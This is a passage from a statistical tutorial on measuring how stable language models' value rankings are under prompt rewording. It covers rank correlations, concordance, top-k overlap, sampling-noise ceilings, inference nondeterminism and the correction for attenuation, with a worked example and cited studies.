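Five values form ten pairs, and P3 reverses one of them, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A randomly chosen pair has the same order in both rankings with probability $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 90% here. The same swap gives a rho of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8, so a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

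Rho squares the differences in rank, so it reacts more strongly than tau when a single value moves a long way. If loyalty jumps from last place to first and every other value drops one place, four of the ten pairs reverse, which gives a tau of 0.2 and a rho of 0. If instead the top three values reverse their order and the bottom two swap, four pairs also reverse and tau is again 0.2, but rho is 0.5 because no value moves more than two places. Tau is the natural choice for questions about pairs, such as whether a model ranks honesty above loyalty. Rho is better for detecting a value whose position depends heavily on the wording.

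Both formulas assume that no two values tie, and ratings often do tie, since a model can give several values a 9. For rho, tied values share the average of their positions, and the researcher computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of positions. For tau, the usual adjustment is tau-b. Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, use it in a simulated marriage market where language models score potential partners:

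$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_1)(C + D + T_2)}}$$

$T_1$ counts the pairs tied only in the first ranking and $T_2$ those tied only in the second. If honesty and harm avoidance had the same mean rating under P3, nine pairs would agree with P1, none would be reversed, and one would be tied only under P3. Tau-b would then be 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95, so a tie lowers tau-b less than a reversal does. If a model gives every value the same rating, the denominator is zero and tau-b is undefined, which is reasonable because there is no ranking to compare.

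### Comparing many rankings

Four wordings make six pairs of rankings. P3 correlates at 0.9 with each of the other three wordings, and those three correlate perfectly with one another, so the mean rho is 0.95. Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, summarises all the rankings in one step. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, give the formula for $m$ rankings of $n$ items:

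$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

$R_i$ is the sum of item $i$'s positions over all the rankings, and $\bar R = m(n+1)/2$ is the average of those sums. W is 1 when the rankings agree completely, because the sums are then as far apart as they can be. Disagreement lowers W because an item's high positions in some rankings offset its low positions in others, which brings the sums closer to their average. In the example, the sums are 5 for honesty, 7 for harm avoidance, 12 for fairness, 16 for autonomy and 20 for loyalty. Their average is 12 and the squared deviations add up to 154, so W = (12 × 154)/(16 × 120) = 0.9625.

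When there are no ties, W and the mean pairwise rho carry the same information:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{4 \times 0.9625 - 1}{3} = 0.95$$

This matches the mean of the six separate correlations. When the rankings are unrelated, the mean rho is about 0, so the identity gives a W of about $1/m$, which is 0.25 for four wordings and 0.05 for twenty. Pan and colleagues describe a W of 0 as essentially random, yet the random value in their results is 0.25, and the identity gives 0.125 for the eight evaluation settings they compare. A W based on a few rankings therefore makes agreement look stronger than it is. Converting it to a mean rho makes studies with different numbers of rankings easier to compare.

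The meaning of a high W depends on where the rankings came from. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Lau, Low and colleagues asked 11 models to rank six qualities by their importance to "your optimal functioning as an LLM". The qualities were ethics and responsibility, social good, performance, adaptive capacity, relational integration (building trust with users) and agency (setting and pursuing goals independently). Each model answered the same prompt 20 times. W across each model's 20 rankings was between 0.66 and 0.98, and it exceeded 0.90 for most models. Lau and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' value rankings are stable and systematic.

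These are repeats of one wording, so W measures stability under sampling and doesn't test surface invariance. If another phrasing of the prompt had produced the opposite ranking, these W values would be the same. If the prompt always listed the six qualities in the same order, any tendency to favour the early ones would repeat across samples and count as stability.

Lau and colleagues used a single prompt for the ranking task, but they varied the phrasing in an earlier step, when they asked open questions under five framings to find out which qualities models mention. Agency accounted for only 9 of 547 coded mentions, almost all of them under two of the framings. This suggests that framing can affect what models mention.

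### Agreement about first place

Rho and tau give a swap at the top of a ranking the same weight as a swap at the bottom. If autonomy and loyalty changed places in P1, rho would be 0.9 and tau 0.8, the same as for P3. But only the swap in P3 changes which value the study reports as the model's highest.

Rankings can be highly correlated and still have different items in first place. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts by how accurately a model answered test questions with each one, then repeated the ranking on five random subsets of the questions. Decoding was deterministic, so the rankings differed because of the questions drawn. For Qwen2.5-7B on subsets of 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the mean rho between subsets was 0.86, but four different prompts came first across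 the five subsets.

More data can improve one measure while the other gets worse. When Du and colleagues increased the subsets from 100 to 200 questions for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mean rho rose from 0.81 to 0.88, but the share of pairs with the same winner fell from six in ten to two in ten. These shares are rough because they are based on five subsets.

Du and colleagues explain the pattern by the spacing of the scores. The poor prompts ranked near the bottom every time, which kept the correlation high, while the good prompts had similar accuracy, so their order kept changing. Values can also be too close in score to keep a stable order. In the ranking task of Lau and colleagues, ethics and responsibility had the best average rank, but it did not differ significantly from that of social good or performance.

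A direct check on the top of the list is the top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest values that two rankings have in common:

$$\text{Overlap@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{k}$$

$T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked values in the two rankings. Between P1 and P3, the overlap is 0 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 2$, because both rankings have the same top two values in opposite order. Two random rankings of $n$ values overlap by $k/n$ on average, so a top-three overlap of 0.6 equals the chance average with five values but is ten times the chance average with 50. Fan and colleagues warn against comparing overlaps between lists of different lengths for this reason.

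With more than two rankings, Pan and colleagues also compute a winner entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_n p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of rankings in which item $i$ comes first. It is 0 if the same item always comes first and 1 if every item does so equally often. In the example, honesty comes first in three wordings and harm avoidance in one, which gives 0.35 even though W is 0.9625. Pan and colleagues themselves compare ways of scoring models on factual questions, and two of their scores both reach a W of 0.87 across the settings. One of those scores put the same model first every time, with an entropy of 0, while the other had an entropy of 0.33.

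Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids choosing a single cut-off. It averages the overlap at every depth and gives the most weight to the top:

$$\text{RBO} = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1}}$$

$A_d$ is the top-$d$ overlap, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Between P1 and P3, $A_1$ is 0 and every other overlap is 1, so RBO is 0.76 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.48 at $p = 0.5$. If only the last two values were swapped, RBO would be 0.96 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.98 at $p = 0.5$. Another common version of the formula, for lists that are only partly observed, gives 0.90 for P1 and P3 at $p = 0.9$. An RBO is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states both $p$ and the version used.

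In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) used RBO to compare models with human experts. Four models read 12 long interviews and named the three Schwartz values that each interviewee expressed most strongly. The best model, Qwen3-30B, matched an average of 1.7 of the experts' three values (57% overlap), but its RBO was only 37%. Kostina and colleagues conclude that the models were better at identifying the right values than at ordering them. With 57% overlap and a random order within each set of three, the formula above gives an RBO of 36% to 38% for $p$ of 0.9 or more. If Kostina and colleagues used similar weights, the model's order therefore contained almost no information about the experts' order.

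### The size of the gaps

Overlap, rho and tau use only the order, so they treat a reversal between two nearly tied values like one between values far apart. Fan and colleagues therefore also weight each reversal by the gap it crosses:

$$V = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ reversed}\,]\;|u_i - u_j|}{\sum_{i<j} |u_i - u_j|}$$

The scores $u_i$ come from a reference ranking, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a reversed pair and 0 otherwise. In P1, the score gaps within the ten pairs add up to 20.8 points, and the one pair that P3 reverses has a gap of 0.6 points. The weighted rate is therefore 2.9%, compared with an unweighted rate of 10%.

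Fan and colleagues compared their simulated agents with a reference based on a Chinese study of mate choice. For male agents run on DeepSeek, tau-b was 0.69, so about 15% of pairs were reversed if ties are ignored. The weighted rate was only 6.4%, so most of those reversals must have been between candidates with similar reference scores. With a simpler prompt that left out the structured preferences, about 36% of pairs were reversed and the weighted rate was 29.8%, so pairs with large score gaps were reversed as well.

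The weighted rate depends on which ranking serves as the reference. With P3 as the reference, the same swap counts for 1.0% instead of 2.9%, because the two values' scores are closer together in P3. The measure also needs scores whose differences are meaningful, such as mean ratings or Bradley-Terry scores, so it doesn't work when the model returns only an ordered list.

None of the measures so far detects a general shift in the ratings. The average rating is one point higher under P2 than under P1, yet rho between the two is exactly 1. Rho also doesn't show that the ratings are closer together under P2, where the gap between honesty and loyalty shrinks from 4.0 points to 3.0. Psychologists call a change in average scores mean-level change and treat it separately from changes in order. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023)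 makes the same distinction for six early language models.

One remedy is to report the mean absolute difference between the scores alongside rho. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, do this for a creativity test in which ten models describe alien creatures and earn up to ten points for features unlike those of Earth animals. One of the rewordings changed "Imagine a creature" to "Picture an organism". The order of the models changed little (rho = 0.88), but every model scored higher, by 2.38 points on average. ("Organism" is also a broader word than "creature", so this may not be purely a change of surface.)

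Across all 15 pairs of wordings, the median rho was 0.75 and the median difference was 1.21 points. Only one pair met both criteria that Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen set in advance, a rho of at least 0.9 and a difference of at most one point. They note that sampling noise may have lowered the correlations, since each model wrote only ten descriptions per reworded prompt. The next section shows how to correct for this noise.

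The table compares P1 with three alternatives: P2, P3, and a copy of P1 in which autonomy and loyalty have exchanged ratings.

| Measure | Question | P2 | P3 | Last two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | How far do values move? | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | How many pairs keep their order? | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top-1 overlap | Is the same value first? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | Do the same two values lead? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
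| RBO ($p = 0.9$) | Do the rankings agree, above all near the top? | 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Weighted reversals | How much of the total gap is reversed? | 0% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Mean absolute difference | How much do the ratings change? | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No single measure both distinguishes all three cases and shows what changed in each. Reporting rho, top-1 overlap and the mean absolute difference together would show a general rise under P2, a new top-ranked value under P3 and a change lower in the ranking in the last case.

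### Long lists with extreme items

Rho can be high for a long list even when rewording completely reshuffles the items researchers care about. Almost any model will prefer a small gift to a nuclear war, however the question is phrased. Easy comparisons like this raise rho but don't test whether the ranking is stable where the order is in doubt.

Suppose that a list has $n$ outcomes and a new wording shuffles $k$ neighbouring ones at random while the rest stay where they are. The average rho is then

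$$\bar\rho = 1 - \frac{k^3 - k}{n^3 - n}$$

Suppose a ranking of 20 outcomes has five great benefits at the top, five catastrophes at the bottom and ten contested outcomes between them. If a new wording shuffles only the contested outcomes, rho is still 0.88 on average. Even if it exactly reverses them, rho is 0.75. Shuffling the middle of a long list lowers rho on average by about the cube of the fraction shuffled, so shuffling half the list lowers it by only about an eighth. In a list of 500 outcomes, the number that Mazeika and colleagues ranked, shuffling the middle 250 would still leave an expected rho of 0.875. Tau falls further, to an average of 0.76 when the ten contested outcomes are shuffled, but it also misses most of the change. The weighted reversal rate has the same weakness, since a catastrophe with a very low score enlarges the total gap in the denominator.

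Agency is the extreme item in the data of Lau and colleagues. All 11 models ranked it last in each of their 20 answers, so Lau and colleagues left it out when they measured agreement between the models, and found a W of 0.717 for the other five qualities. Including agency would raise W to 0.84. Even if the models' rankings of the other five had cancelled out completely, their unanimous last place for agency would have produced a W of 0.43.

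Lau and colleagues kept agency in another comparison, where it has a large effect on the measured agreement. They had 75 models and 376 people in the United States rate the same six qualities from 0 to 10, and concluded that most models reproduced the human order and that some exaggerated the differences. In their published averages, people gave agency 3.55 and the other qualities between 6.73 and 7.46, while the models gave agency 1.79 and the others between 8.83 and 9.81. The Pearson correlation between these two sets of averages is 0.98 with agency and 0.04 without it. Spearman's rho falls from 0.49 to 0.10 when agency is removed, because people put adaptive capacity first and the models put it fourth.

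Agency ranks last for both models and people, but their average rankings of the other five show almost no agreement. Individual models may follow the human order more closely than the average of all 75 does. The human order may also be uncertain, because the five human averages are within three quarters of a point of each other.

A partial solution is to sort the items into domains, such as money, animal welfare and public policy, and calculate a correlation within each domain as well as over the whole list. Suppose 20 outcomes fall into four domains of five, and everything in one domain ranks above everything in the next under every wording. If the order within each domain is random, the overall rho still averages 0.94, while the average within domains is 0. This is one reason to read the overall correlations in the deployment-context study by Trhlik and colleagues, discussed in a later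 section, alongside those within domains.

Correlations within small domains are noisy. Two random orders of five items have a rho of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, so the average over several domains and pairs of wordings is more informative than any single figure. The researcher should also choose the domains before seeing the results. Correlations within domains can only supplement the overall correlation, because they leave out comparisons between domains, and some of those are contested too, such as money against animal lives.

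### Order within a model and order between models

Researchers use "rank stability" to mean two things. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) takes the distinction from psychology. Ipsative stability is how consistently one individual's values keep the same order, such as whether Jack always cares more about tradition than about benevolence. Rank-order stability is how consistently individuals keep the same order on one value, such as whether Jack always cares more about tradition than Jane does. For language models, a claim about one model's value ranking depends on ipsative stability, while a claim that one model values honesty more than another depends on rank-order stability.

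Rewording can preserve the order of values within each model while changing the order of models on a given value, or the reverse. Suppose that under one wording model A rates honesty 8 and loyalty 4, and model B rates them 7 and 5. Under a second wording, A's rating for honesty drops to 6.5 and B's rises to 7.5, while their ratings for loyalty stay the same. Both models still rate honesty above loyalty, so the order within each model is stable. But A rates honesty higher than B does under the first wording and lower under the second.

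Kovač and colleagues measured both ipsative and rank-order stability in 21 models that are now outdated. Each model first held a short conversation with another copy of itself about one of five topics, such as chess or a joke. It then answered a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. The researchers correlated the results between each pair of topics and averaged the correlations. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest ipsative stability, 0.84, when it answered without playing a role. It also had the highest rank-order stability, though only 0.43, when it played 60 characters from Tolkien's books.

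The individuals in the second figure are characters played by one model, Mixtral. The figure measures how consistently Mixtral kept those characters apart, not whether the order of different models is stable. The two figures also come from different set-ups, one with roles and one without, so the kind of stability measured isn't the only reason they differ. Neither figure measures surface invariance under rewording, because the contexts were conversation topics. The correlations in *AlienBench* do involve rewording, but they compare the order of ten models on one score. This makes them evidence about rank-order stability, but they can't show whether any one model would keep its values in the same order.

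High ipsative stability may also reflect an order that most models share. In Lau and colleagues' study, the 11 models' rankings of the five qualities other than agency had a Kendall's W of 0.717, which corresponds to a mean Spearman's rho of 0.69 between pairs of models. If one model's rankings of those qualities under two wordings correlated at 0.7, they would agree about as well as the average rankings of two different models do.

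## Measuring sampling noise by asking the same question again

A correlation of 0.9 between the rankings from two wordings could mean that the wording matters, or it could be the highest correlation that sampling noise allows. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how well the model's rankings correlate when the wording stays the same.

In the invented example, honesty and harm avoidance swap places under P3. Suppose wording has no effect and the true gap is 0.5 every time, which is the average gap over the four wordings. Single ratings have a variance of 1.0, so the mean of ten ratings has a variance of 0.1, and the difference between two such means has a variance of 0.2. The chance that noise alone reverses the two values under one wording is

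$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{1/10 + 1/10}}\right) = \Phi(-1.12) \approx 0.13$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. The chance of at least one reversal in four wordings is $1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$. A study like this one would therefore find a swap at the top 43% of the time even if wording did nothing, so the swap under P3 doesn't show a wording effect. It doesn't rule one out either. With 40 ratings per cell instead of ten, the two probabilities fall to about 0.01 and 0.05, and a swap would be much harder to put down to chance.

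### Collecting the repeats

Evaluation software often saves a model's replies and returns the saved copy when the same prompt is sent again, even in a new session. Unless the researcher turns this off, the repeated answers will be identical and sampling noise will appear to be zero.

A fixed random seed has the same effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, that can reproduce an answer from its seed even above temperature zero. This helps other people check a study, but repeats within the study need different seeds.

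The model version, temperature, length limit and all other settings should be the same for every repeat and every wording. Lin's workflow for psychologists includes recording these settings, the provider and the date, and archiving the exact prompts and raw replies. The date matters because, as Żatuchin points out, a provider can change the numerical precision or routing behind a named version without changing the name. If a researcher runs P1 on Monday and P3 on Friday, a change in between would look like a wording effect. Sending the wordings in random order spreads any drift across all of them.

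Every wording needs repeats, because rewording can change how noisy the answers are. Suppose a model prefers honesty to harm avoidance 60% of the time under one wording and 90% under another. Two answers to the first wording agree 52% of the time, two answers to the second agree 82% of the time, and one answer to each agree 58% of the time. A researcher who repeats only the first wording would conclude that rewording raises agreement from 52% to 58%. But agreement between answers to the same wording averages 67% across the two wordings, so rewording lowers agreement by nine percentage points.

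The number of repeats depends on how far apart the items are. Żatuchin's first version recommended fixed numbers, but withdrew them because the analysis behind them had used synthetic data. The corrected version runs a small pilot and then applies

$$n = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance among repeats}}{\text{variance between items}}$$

which gives a reliability of 0.80. In Żatuchin's data on brand recommendations, five repeats gave a reliability of 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 for five versions of a single question (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52).

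For the invented example, the rule requires only two repeats because loyalty and autonomy are so far below the other values. With two repeats, noise would still reverse the order of honesty and harm avoidance 31% of the time. The rule is therefore reasonable for the ranking as a whole but not for close pairs.

Sometimes the repeats are identical. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate people's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". They sent each prompt 20 times at temperature 1, and all 2,400 answers to the "only" sentences were 5 out of 5. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the answers stayed very stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, changing the temperature has little effect, and further repeats of that prompt waste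 money.

Brousse and Radpour also point out that repeats of one model vary around a single judgment, while answers from different people reflect real differences between them. A thousand repeats therefore give a precise estimate for one model and one prompt. Lin warns against analysing these repeats as if they came from a thousand participants.

### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

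At temperature zero, a narrow preference and a strong one produce the same answers, so the answers don't show the uncertainty that remains in the model's probabilities.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, and the variance rises to 1/4. Lowering the temperature moves randomness into the differences between questions, where repeating each question can't average it out. The same can happen with differences between wordings, since at temperature zero a rewording that shifts a preference from 51% to 49% reverses every answer.

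Even then, the answers aren't always identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 still gives 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240.

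A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab found that a graphics processor gave exactly the same result when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, but computing one row by itself gave a different result from computing it as part of the full matrix. The hardware behaved predictably, but a user can't see or control who else is sending requests.

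These rounding differences are tiny and usually leave the most probable token unchanged, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a small error can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then change too. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the final answers.

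In a value study at temperature zero, most flips will therefore be between values that nearly tie. The share of flips is hard to interpret, though. If honesty wins seven times out of ten, this may reflect how often the server's load changed the rounding in honesty's favor, rather than a 70% preference for honesty.

Lin's claim that temperature zero gives near-perfect consistency between repeats is true of some models but not of others. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) repeated identical prompts to 25 models, all but one at temperature zero. In 33 of their 98 combinations of model and task, repeated answers agreed at least 99% of the time, but in the worst case they agreed only 63% of the time.

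People who run their own models can remove most of this variation with software that keeps the order of addition fixed. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version. Joshi and colleagues oppose making such determinism the default, because a single fixed answer hides the distribution behind it. Their objection is reasonable for value rankings, because fixed arithmetic makes a run reproducible but can't show whether the second-placed value lost narrowly. Finding that out requires repeated runs above temperature zero or access to the probabilities themselves.

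### When token probabilities can replace repeats

If the whole answer is a single token, such as "A" or "8", one request can replace many repeats. Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and people who run an open model can read the probability of every token. In the earlier example of a model that rates honesty 7, 8 or 9, the probabilities give an expected rating of 7.85, with a variance of 0.31. Thousands of repeats at temperature 1 would converge on the same figures.

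In the example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reading the model's answer probabilities instead of sampling one answer per question reduces the variance of the estimated score by two thirds. This removes the noise from sampling answers, so the remaining variance comes only from differences between questions.

The probabilities have to cover the complete answer. Some models write "10" as a "1" followed by a "0", so the probability of "1" as the first token combines a rating of 1 with a rating of 10. Rounding also makes the probabilities slightly unstable, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes small differences between runs. They are worth reading a few times, but this takes far fewer readings than the number of repeated answers sampling would need.

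This shortcut doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers. Once the model has written "so honesty matters more here", it may give "A" a probability of 99.9%. That probability depends on the reasoning already written, and on another attempt the reasoning might favor harm avoidance and lead to 99.9% for "B". The researcher therefore has to sample many chains of reasoning to measure the variation between them.

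### Subtracting the noise

The repeat ceiling is a model's agreement with itself on identical prompts. Agreement across wordings can't be expected to exceed this ceiling, so the simplest correction is to subtract it from the ceiling. The clinical-decisions study did this informally by comparing paraphrase flip rates with a 3% retest baseline. *JudgeSense* does it on a much larger scale, for models that judge other models' output.

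The benchmark has 880 human-labeled items from existing collections. The judges decide whether statements are true (250 items), rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 (250), pick the more relevant of two passages (250) and pick the better of two responses (130). In the last two tasks, every pair appears in both orders. Each item has two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each judge answers each instruction twice.

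Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of answer $k$ under the two instructions. Two answers to the first instruction agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two answers to the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one answer to each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Subtracting the average repeat agreement from the agreement across wordings gives

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

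The result is zero if rewording leaves the probabilities unchanged and negative otherwise. Almost any rewording changes them a little, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ask whether the loss exceeds 0.02 and put little weight on showing that it differs from zero. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

They also excluded the 11 of 98 judge-task combinations with repeat agreement below 0.90. The table gives the average loss for each task with and without this exclusion.

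| Task | Judges above the bar | Average loss | Average loss without the bar | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 19 | 0.181 | 0.158 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy (yes or no) | 24 | 0.057 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Better response (A or B) | 20 | 0.045 | 0.042 | No |
| More relevant passage (A or B) | 24 | 0.034 | 0.039 | No |

The results in the last column depend on whether the judges are treated as independent. Seven of the 25 come from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so they may also be sensitive to the same wording changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues group the judges by company, which makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. Without this grouping, every task would have passed.

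Much of the loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. A scale with more points has more boundaries that a rewording can push an answer across, and most disagreements were by a single point. A yes-or-no question, however, doesn't register a change from a confident yes to a hesitant one.

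This is the second version of the benchmark, and Bellibatlu and colleagues explain why they withdrew the first. It had 75 items written directly into the code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks. The right answer always came first in the paired tasks, so a judge that always said "A" looked perfect. In one instruction "YES" meant that the statement was wrong, which made consistent judges look inconsistent. That fault produced nearly the same flip rate in every model, which pointed to the instruction as the cause. No independent person or model has checked whether the new version's 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgment, which is an important gap.

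The design also works for value rankings because it never uses the correct answers. A researcher can ask each value question twice in each of two wordings and make the same subtraction. The sizes of the losses can't be assumed to apply to value rankings, since rating a summary is a different task from weighing honesty against loyalty.

A rewording like P2 can also change many ratings without changing the order of the values, so agreement between individual answers doesn't measure agreement between rankings. A study of value rankings should therefore compute its ceiling with the same measure it uses to compare wordings, such as rho or top-1 overlap.

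### A low ceiling can look like stability

Subtracting agreement across wordings from repeat agreement can badly understate a wording effect when the answers are noisy. Suppose a model always picks honesty under one wording and never under another. Its repeat agreement is 1 and its agreement across wordings is 0, so the loss is 1. Now suppose a noisier model picks honesty 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second. The majority answer also reverses, but repeats agree 58% of the time and answers across wordings agree 42% of the time, so the loss is only 0.16.

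This follows from the formula, because the loss is the square of the probability that moves from one answer to another, and less probability can move when the answers are noisy.

On the coherence task, one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave matching answers 63.0% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 62.8% of the time across wordings, a loss of 0.002. Llama-3.1-8B always gave matching answers when the wording was repeated, and its loss was 0.332. These losses alone don't show that the DeepSeek model is far more robust, because its 95% interval extends to 0.062, the loss that would result if rewording moved 25% of the probability from one rating to another on every item.

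The same model can also appear more robust to rewording when it becomes less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and again through an agent harness, a program that gave it the items in batches of 50 and didn't let the researchers set the temperature. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. A researcher should therefore measure repeat agreement through the same connection and software as the rest of the study.

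The 0.90 bar is meant to prevent these mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues adopted it after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered the ceiling to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. The bar can itself bias the results, because the ceiling is used to calculate the loss. Their largest effect would have been smaller without the bar, so they were right to report results with and without it. A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee enough data. In 36 of the 87 remaining combinations, the estimated loss was too small for the study to detect reliably.

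*JudgeSense* compares single answers, but a value ranking can use the average of many. Averaging raises the ceiling, so for value rankings it is better than discarding the noisy cases. In the invented example, the ceiling is 0.965 with ten ratings per value and would be about 0.73 with only one.

### Dividing by the ceiling

A ceiling of 0.965 still leaves some noise in the comparison. Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, proposed a way to remove it from correlations, known as the correction for attenuation:

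$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the scores under wordings A and B, $r_{AA}$ is the correlation between two batches of repeats under A, and $r_{BB}$ is the corresponding correlation under B. If both wordings have the same ceiling, the formula divides $r_{AB}$ by that ceiling.

Division works better than subtraction for the noisy 70/30 model. If each answer is scored +1 for honesty and −1 for harm avoidance, the average product of two answers is 0.16 for repeats and −0.16 across wordings. Dividing the second by the first gives −1, a complete reversal. But dividing by 0.16 also magnifies errors. An error of 0.05 in the numerator changes the ratio by about 0.31, so a low average for repeats is still a reason to collect more of them.

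The calculation for the invented example starts from the 20 cell means:

1. Within each wording, take the variance of the five scores. The average over the four wordings is 2.835.
2. For each pair of wordings, take the covariance of their scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The average over the six pairs is 2.62.
3. Divide the covariance by the variance to get the agreement across wordings, 2.62/2.835 = 0.925.
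4. Each cell mean contains noise with a variance of 0.1, so the repeat ceiling is (2.835 − 0.1)/2.835 = 0.965.
5. Divide the agreement by the ceiling: 0.925/0.965 = 0.96.

Without sampling noise, the scores would agree at about 0.96. Sampling noise causes roughly half of the gap from perfect agreement, and wording causes the rest.

The 0.925 is lower than the ordinary correlation between the wordings, which averages 0.97, because it also counts differences in how spread out the scores are. Correcting the ordinary correlations instead gives an average of 1.01. An estimated correlation can exceed 1 when the data are noisy, though a true correlation cannot. The result suggests that much of the remaining wording effect comes from P2 narrowing the spread of the ratings and P4 widening it, rather than from values changing rank.

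The two batches used to compute a ceiling should each be as large as the batches being compared. If a researcher has only ten ratings per cell and splits them into two sets of five, the ceiling is 0.93. Dividing 0.925 by that gives 0.99, which would hide most of the wording effect. The researcher can instead estimate the noise from the spread of the individual ratings, as in step 4.

For scores, the correction is exact apart from estimation error if the noise is independent between batches. Independent noise doesn't change the expected covariance between wordings, but it increases the variance of the scores under each wording. Dividing the correlation between wordings by the ceiling corrects for this added variance.

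Noise doesn't simply add to ranks in this way. Suppose that under wording A honesty leads harm avoidance very slightly, with fairness far behind, while under wording B all three are far apart in the same order. The true rankings are identical, so a perfect correction would give a rho of 1. But in each new batch under A, honesty and harm avoidance are about equally likely to come first. The average rho is 0.75 between two batches under A, 0.75 between a batch under A and one under B, and 1 between two batches under B. The correction therefore gives $0.75/\sqrt{0.75 \times 1} = 0.87$.

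In this case, the division recovers the correlation between the values' average positions over many batches. Honesty and harm avoidance both average 1.5 under A, while under B they average 1 and 2. This can still be informative, because it shows that first place is less secure under A. But 0.87 isn't the agreement between the two noise-free rankings. A researcher who has scores should apply the correction to those and report the uncorrected rho next to its repeat ceiling.

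## Splitting the variance between wording and sampling

After correction for noise, the four wordings in the invented example agree at 0.96, but this figure doesn't show how far a wording moves the ratings or whether it moves them all together. To find out, researchers divide the variance of the answers into components, one for each source of variation, and compare their sizes.

### The law of total variance

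Suppose a researcher picks a wording $w$ at random and collects one answer $X$ about honesty. The law of total variance divides the variance of that answer into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid w)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid w])$$

The first part, sampling noise, is the average variance among repeats of one wording. The second part, the wording effect, is the variance of the wordings' average answers. Honesty's averages under the four wordings are 8.0, 8.6, 7.4 and 8.0. If these averages were exact, the wording variance would be 0.18. Sampling noise adds 1.0, so wording would account for 15% of the total variance of 1.18.

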